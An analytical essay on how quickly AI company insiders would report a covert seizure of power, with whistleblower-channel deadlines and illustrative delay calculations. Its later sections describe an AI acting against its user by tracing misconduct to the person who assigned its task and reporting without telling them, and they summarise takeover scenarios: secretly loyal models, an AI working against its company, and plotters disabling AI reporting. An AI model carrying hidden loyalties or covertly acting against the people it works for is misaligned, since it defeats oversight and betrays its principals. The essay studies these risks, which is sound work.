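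A Justice Department programme gives both employees and companies a reason to report quickly. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, explains that people who report certain corporate crimes can receive part of the money forfeited, but only if the government did not already know. Companies can usually avoid prosecution if they report themselves promptly and within 120 days of an internal complaint. The SEC's 120-day rule, by contrast, lets an employee who reports internally first keep that earlier date for their report to the SEC.

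### How the deadlines compare with a 34-day window

None of these routes obliges anyone to stop a plot within a week.

| Route | Would a secret seizure of power qualify? | Deadline for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as misconduct | Yes | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days |
| OpenAI, as an AI safety concern | Probably | None |
| Anthropic's published policy | If it breaches the safety commitments | Unclear |
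| Google DeepMind | Probably | Apparently 7 days, then 30 and 90 |
| xAI | Probably, if it breaks the law | None as of November 2025 |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 53 internal channel | If it breaches SB 53 or counts as a catastrophic risk | Monthly updates |
| California's attorney general | If it breaks the law | None in SB 53 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | If it breaches EU law | 7 days, then feedback within 3 months |
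| FBI or police | If it involves a crime | No fixed deadline |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, but it is not yet law | None |

The hypothetical engineer had 34 days left when she noticed the false record. If she had reported it that day and received an update on day 30, she would have had four days to try someone else. But she took 28 days to become convinced, which left six. Six days is enough for OpenAI to acknowledge a report, but an employer that follows the Directive's seven-day limit might take longer.

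### Why employers want to hear first

AI companies have a stronger case for secrecy than most employers. OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets when it published its revised policy, and cited the importance of its technology to US national security. If an employee leaked a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a hostile government could run the model. Even a well-meant disclosure could expose security measures, because the logs that prove improper access may also show how the company controls access.

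OpenAI says it prefers to discuss AI safety concerns through normal business channels because people need a lot of context to evaluate them. Transformer reports that executives fear staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

These are better arguments against telling a journalist than against telling a public authority. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and state officials must consider trade secrets and national security before sharing them. But LawAI points out that the law does not require the state's external channels to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. Better protection for reports at the attorney general's office would reassure both the company and the employee.

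Employees also have reason to be wary of internal channels. AIWI cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That is partly because many people report internally first, so the figure does not show that reporting externally is safe. Company lawyers who receive a report also have a duty to the company, so an employee could be badly mistaken to expect them to act as her own lawyers.

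### Measures that could shorten the delay

Independent advice might have shortened the 28 days the engineer spent making up her mind, though faster replies would not have. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets AI company insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The engineer could have asked whether a faulty meter could produce the mismatch she had seen. If the expert had ruled that out, she might not have needed to wait for several more weekly signs.

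But the expert could not inspect the record and might only be able to say that the mismatch was suspicious. There seems to be no public evidence on how quickly the experts answer or whether people report sooner after consulting them. The service addresses a real problem, since many respondents in AIWI's early survey doubted their ability to judge a risk.

AIWI also advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they raise a high-stakes concern. Its Contact Hub connects them with free legal help, and it offers grants for defence costs. Finding a lawyer after discovering a plot could take several days, but an employee who already had one could call the same evening. The evidence for this is thin, because the Ukraine officer's quick complaint is a single case and the officer had a formal procedure to follow.

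OpenAI's Integrity Line lets the compliance team send questions to someone whose name it does not know, and OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify them. Two-way anonymous contact could help the recipient as well as the employee, because the recipient could ask for details when a report is too vague to investigate. It might also have helped the Observer check Katharine Gun's memo sooner.

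Anonymity is weakest when few people know about the wrongdoing. If only three people could see the usage record, the executive would have few suspects. LawAI expects that companies could often work out who had reported, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying. A two-way line to an outside authority would at least keep the report itself away from the company's leaders.

Allegation escrow is meant to reduce the risk of speaking first. A witness gives a report to a third party, who keeps it sealed until a second person files a matching report, then releases both. It suits offences such as sexual harassment, where one offender may have several victims who do not know about one another. A secret plot may have only one witness, whose report would then stay sealed.

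Suppose each witness independently has a 10% chance of reporting directly within the window. Escrow feels safer, so if it is available, each has a 40% chance of using it in time, and nobody reports directly. The chance of a timely warning would be:

| Number of witnesses | Direct reporting | Escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 35% |
| 5 | 41% | 66% |

With these invented figures, escrow helps when at least three people have noticed the plot and does harm when only one or two have. The operator could limit the harm by asking each witness, after perhaps three days without a match, whether to forward their report anyway. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether escrow would make AI company staff report sooner.

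The operator would also have to recognize that two different signs, such as a false usage record and an unexplained payment, belonged to the same plot. A plotter could submit a fake report to find out whether a colleague had already reported the plot. To prevent that, the operator would have to send matching reports to an authority before telling either person about the match.

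## Whether a covert seizure of power would be reported in days or weeks

There is no public record of anyone at an AI company discovering a covert seizure of power. Any estimate of how quickly a witness would report one therefore depends on how closely the plot would resemble wrongdoing people have reported before.

### What scenario writers assume about insiders

Coups have always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse or talk. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this protection. Anyone who tried to raise a private army today would need so many people for so long that someone would notice. If AI could design and build the weapons, the plotters would not need human workers who might blow the whistle.

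One of its scenarios needs only one plotter. A chief executive orders the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive while appearing to serve everyone. Each generation passes this loyalty on to the next, until the armed forces are using systems that would obey the executive in a coup.

Such a plot would probably last much longer than 30 days, because the plotters would have to wait for new models and for the military to adopt them. Witnesses would have more time to report it, but only if they could see signs of it. In April 2025 Forethought judged that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it would take so much technical effort. It expected this to become much easier once AI could do the work.

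Forethought recommends protecting whistleblowers, but only as a backup in case other kinds of transparency fail. It relies more on rules that AI systems follow, audits for secret loyalties, and security measures that apply even to senior executives.

An insider does speak up in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025. The company in it, OpenBrain, sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety, fearing they might blow the whistle. The government later wiretaps employees' communications. In September 2027, researchers find signs that the newest AI is working against the company, and they circulate a memo. In October, someone leaks it to the New York Times.

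The leak therefore comes within two months of the memo, and perhaps within days. That is faster than in most real cases, but by then OpenBrain's AI is making a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. The story leads to subpoenas and a government oversight committee, while the chief executive proposes carrying on at almost full speed. The forecast then splits into two endings, depending on whether the company slows down.

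The fictional whistleblower also has an easier task than a witness to a human plot would. The researchers could write and circulate the memo because it exposed a misbehaving AI rather than their leaders. A plotting executive's colleagues would be unlikely to find the evidence already collected in a memo. The AI Futures Project has since published a scenario in which a chief executive does insert secret loyalties. A commenter suggests exploring a version in which the company's leadership knows about them, which would create more potential witnesses.

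Rob Wiblin interviewed Tom Davidson, one of the main researchers behind the Forethought report, for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Wiblin suggested that a conspirator might back out and expose the others, and that fear of this might stop them from starting. Davidson agreed that this was an obstacle, but said that successful coups often begin with small steps that build trust, and that someone with the right AI might need no conspirators. Wiblin then suggested that plotters could agree to let a loyal AI monitor their messages for signs of betrayal.

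Davidson still thought a takeover was unlikely. Power is widely spread today, and most employees of an AI company would not want a handful of colleagues to control it. That gives them a reason to insist on safeguards early, which may be more useful than hoping one of them will report a plot later.

### Reasons to expect a faster report than in ordinary fraud

A seizure of power would be far more serious than a padded expense claim, and people respond to danger they can see, as bystanders did in Peter Fischer's research. In NAVEX's hotline data, people report safety concerns sooner than accounting concerns, and employers confirm 83% of reports about imminent threats.

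But seriousness alone does not seem to make people act quickly. Bribery is a grave offence, yet employers take longer to close bribery cases than almost any other kind. South Korea's generals had heard talk of martial law, about as serious as a warning can be, and none of them is known to have told parliament. In the fast cases, the danger was easy to recognize, and people who plot in secret try to keep it hidden.

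AI company staff may be unusually quick to recognize a covert seizure of power. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, July 2026) reports that staff asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down. People who already think about catastrophe should need less persuading than the average employee, much as Katharine Gun needed little persuading about the war in Iraq.

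But most of this alarm is about AI escaping control, and an engineer watching for a rogue model may overlook a dishonest boss. Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. He may well be right, but an employee who trusts the company's leaders will need more evidence before suspecting them.

Staff at an AI company can copy a log or a chat message in seconds, and a reporter can do more with it than with a vague phone call. Some staff also know journalists already. Having a document and a contact can shorten the delay by days, but it does little to reduce the time a witness takes to decide or a newspaper takes to check the story. Frances Haugen had a contact from the start, yet her stories took nine months to appear.

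### Reasons to expect a slower report

The early steps of a plot could look like ordinary work. Davidson's examples include leaders who keep quiet about an impressive new capability, or who write an AI's rules so that it ultimately obeys their own small group. They could say safety required this. An undisclosed project on lobbying Congress might gradually turn to illegitimate methods. Davidson also thinks the person seizing power may not plan it from the start and may keep accumulating influence until the opportunity appears, so for much of that time colleagues would have no plot to report.

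Signs like these add very little to a witness's suspicion. The engineer in the earlier example needed four signs that each doubled the odds. If each sign multiplied the odds by only 1.2, she would need 15.

Involving many people also doesn't guarantee that anyone will object. Davidson and Wiblin discuss Volkswagen, whose engineers built software that made cars run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute more at other times. Many people must have worked on it, although it was plainly illegal. They probably arrived at the full scheme in stages, since people might have objected if someone had proposed all of it at a meeting.

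A company's leaders also control most of the internal channels. At OpenAI, these run through the legal team, as Transformer notes. Employees who still trust the company should therefore take longer to report outside, because they will report internally first and wait. Those who already suspect the leaders may go outside sooner, since employees who distrusted senior management reported externally about twice as often in the Ethics Resource Center's survey.

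The number of people who could witness wrongdoing at AI companies is falling as AI agents do more of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures on how much work their agents do. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and its Claude models write more than 90% of the code it adopts. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. If an executive misused those agents, the evidence could sit in a transcript that no one reads.

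Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the broad direction of research and approve major decisions, such as releasing a model, so a plot that needed such an approval would have to get past someone. But the companies expect AI to be able to develop its successors without any human involvement in 2027 or 2028, so evidence from workplaces staffed by people may soon be a poor guide to how quickly a plot would be reported.

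Employees with most of their wealth in company shares have a further reason to wait, although some are rich enough to leave. The reasons to report quickly mostly apply once a witness understands what is happening, and concealment and automation make it less likely that anyone will understand in time. An engineer who found a written order to steal a model might well tell an outsider within days, but probably would not do so after finding a false usage record.

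### An illustrative calculation for 7, 14 and 30 days

The hotline records allow a rough estimate of how many people would report outside their organization within a short time. The estimate illustrates how the delays add up, but it is not a forecast, because no hotline has data on plots of this kind.

The calculation starts with NAVEX's figures for business integrity, where the median gap between incident and report is 8 days and the 75th percentile is 22. A lognormal curve needs two numbers, the median *m* and the log spread *s*, which is the standard deviation of the delays' natural logarithms. On such a curve, the 75th percentile lies 0.674 log spreads above the median, so *s* = ln(22/8) / 0.674, or 1.5. The share of people who have reported by day *t* is then

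share = Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / *s*)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 30 days, ln(30/8) / 1.5 is 0.88, and Φ(0.88) is 81%.

Most of those first reports would be internal. Suppose each person then waits for the employer to close the case before telling anyone outside. The median case takes 28 days to close, and the same method gives a log spread of 0.89. Adding the two delays numerically gives the second row of this table. The third row assumes that only one reporter in ten ever goes outside, which is close to the share in the Australian surveys.

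| | Within 7 days | Within 14 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, usually internal | 46% | 65% | 81% |
| External report, if every reporter eventually makes one | 1% | 7% | 31% |
| External report, if one reporter in ten makes one | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

Most of the delay in the second row comes from waiting for the employer. Even someone who reported internally on the day of the incident would have only a 53% chance of seeing the case closed by day 30.

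Several of the assumptions are doubtful. The calculation applies percentiles for organizations to individual people, who probably vary more. Raising the first log spread from 1.5 to 2 would lower the 81% to about 75%. The calculation also assumes that the two delays are unrelated. If people who were quicker to report also waited less time for an answer, more people would be quick at both steps, and the 31% would rise, to about 43% in the extreme case. If they waited longer instead, the 31% would fall.

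The time a company takes to close a case is a poor estimate of how long an employee will wait before reporting outside. Employees usually don't know when a case will close, and a frightened one may give up on the company after a few days. If everyone waited one week after the internal report, 76% could report outside within 30 days instead of 31%. But the share would be about 9% if cases took as long to close as bribery cases, which have a median of 68 days.

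The calculation leaves out witnesses who never report. If 65% of witnesses report to anyone, as in the Ethics Resource Center's 2011 survey, the final 3% becomes 2%. The calculation also leaves out the time an outsider needs to act on a report. A regulator who needed a week would have to receive the report by day 23, which lowers the 31% to about 20%.

### Which assumption matters most

The choice of hotline category makes little difference. With accounting concerns in place of business integrity, the final 30-day figure falls from 3% to about 2%, and with safety concerns it rises to about 4%. Two other assumptions matter much more:

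| Change to the calculation | Within 7 days | Within 14 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Every reporter eventually goes outside | 1% | 7% | 31% |
| The one in ten who go outside do so at once | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Every reporter goes outside at once | 46% | 65% | 81% |

With a 30-day window, the share of insiders who ever report outside matters more than whether they report internally first. Raising that share from a tenth to everyone multiplies the number who report outside in time by ten, while skipping the internal stage less than triples it. With a 7-day window, skipping the internal stage matters more, because hardly anyone who waits for an internal case to close can report outside in time, however willing they are. At two weeks, the two changes have about the same effect.

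A more hopeful but still plausible assumption is that 30% of reporters go outside, as among employees who distrusted senior management, and that they give the company one week first. About 23% of reporters would then tell an outsider within 30 days, or 15% of all witnesses if a third stay silent. That is five times the 3% in the first calculation, but a single witness would still be unlikely to tell an outsider in time.

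### Several witnesses and their shared reasons for silence

Extra witnesses raise the chance of a report most when they decide independently. If 20 people each had an independent 3.1% chance of reporting outside the organization within 30 days, the chance that at least one would report in that time would be 47%.

The same 3.1% could arise in a different way. Perhaps nine plots in ten look so innocent, or their leaders so frightening, that no witness ever goes outside, while in the tenth every witness eventually would. Each witness to that tenth plot has a 31% chance of reporting outside within 30 days, so the average over all plots is still 3.1%. But extra witnesses now help much less:

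| Number of witnesses | Each decides independently | All silent in nine plots out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 15% | 8% |
| 20 | 47% | 10% |

The chance in the last column cannot exceed 10%, however many people notice. The true chance probably lies between the two columns, because colleagues hear the same cover story and hold shares in the same company.

A witness with different reasons to speak or stay silent would therefore be more useful than another colleague on the same team. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that companies train the AI systems they use internally to report misconduct, because staff may lose sight of the details as AI takes over the work. In its main example, an agent asked to speed up training code finds that an outside account can reach unreleased models. The agent traces the change that allowed this to the person who assigned the task, and reports the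 evidence without telling them.

An AI system has no shares to lose and could report within minutes, but it might also raise too many false alarms. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents wrongly reported someone once a year, investigators would receive about 82 mistaken reports a day. The larger difficulty, as *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out, is that the organization that makes an AI agent can monitor and modify its internal workings. Leaders plotting to seize power could switch off its reporting or have the reports sent to themselves. Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup, but this would work only if the plotters could not remove that feature.

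Outside reviewers might also reach people who would not come forward unprompted. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite evidence that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from upper management, although others may censor themselves. A reviewer who asks a direct question also spares the employee from deciding whom to contact. But even the more ambitious versions of the proposal involve a review only every 12 months, so a 30-day plot would have about an 8% chance of being under way when the reviewers arrived.
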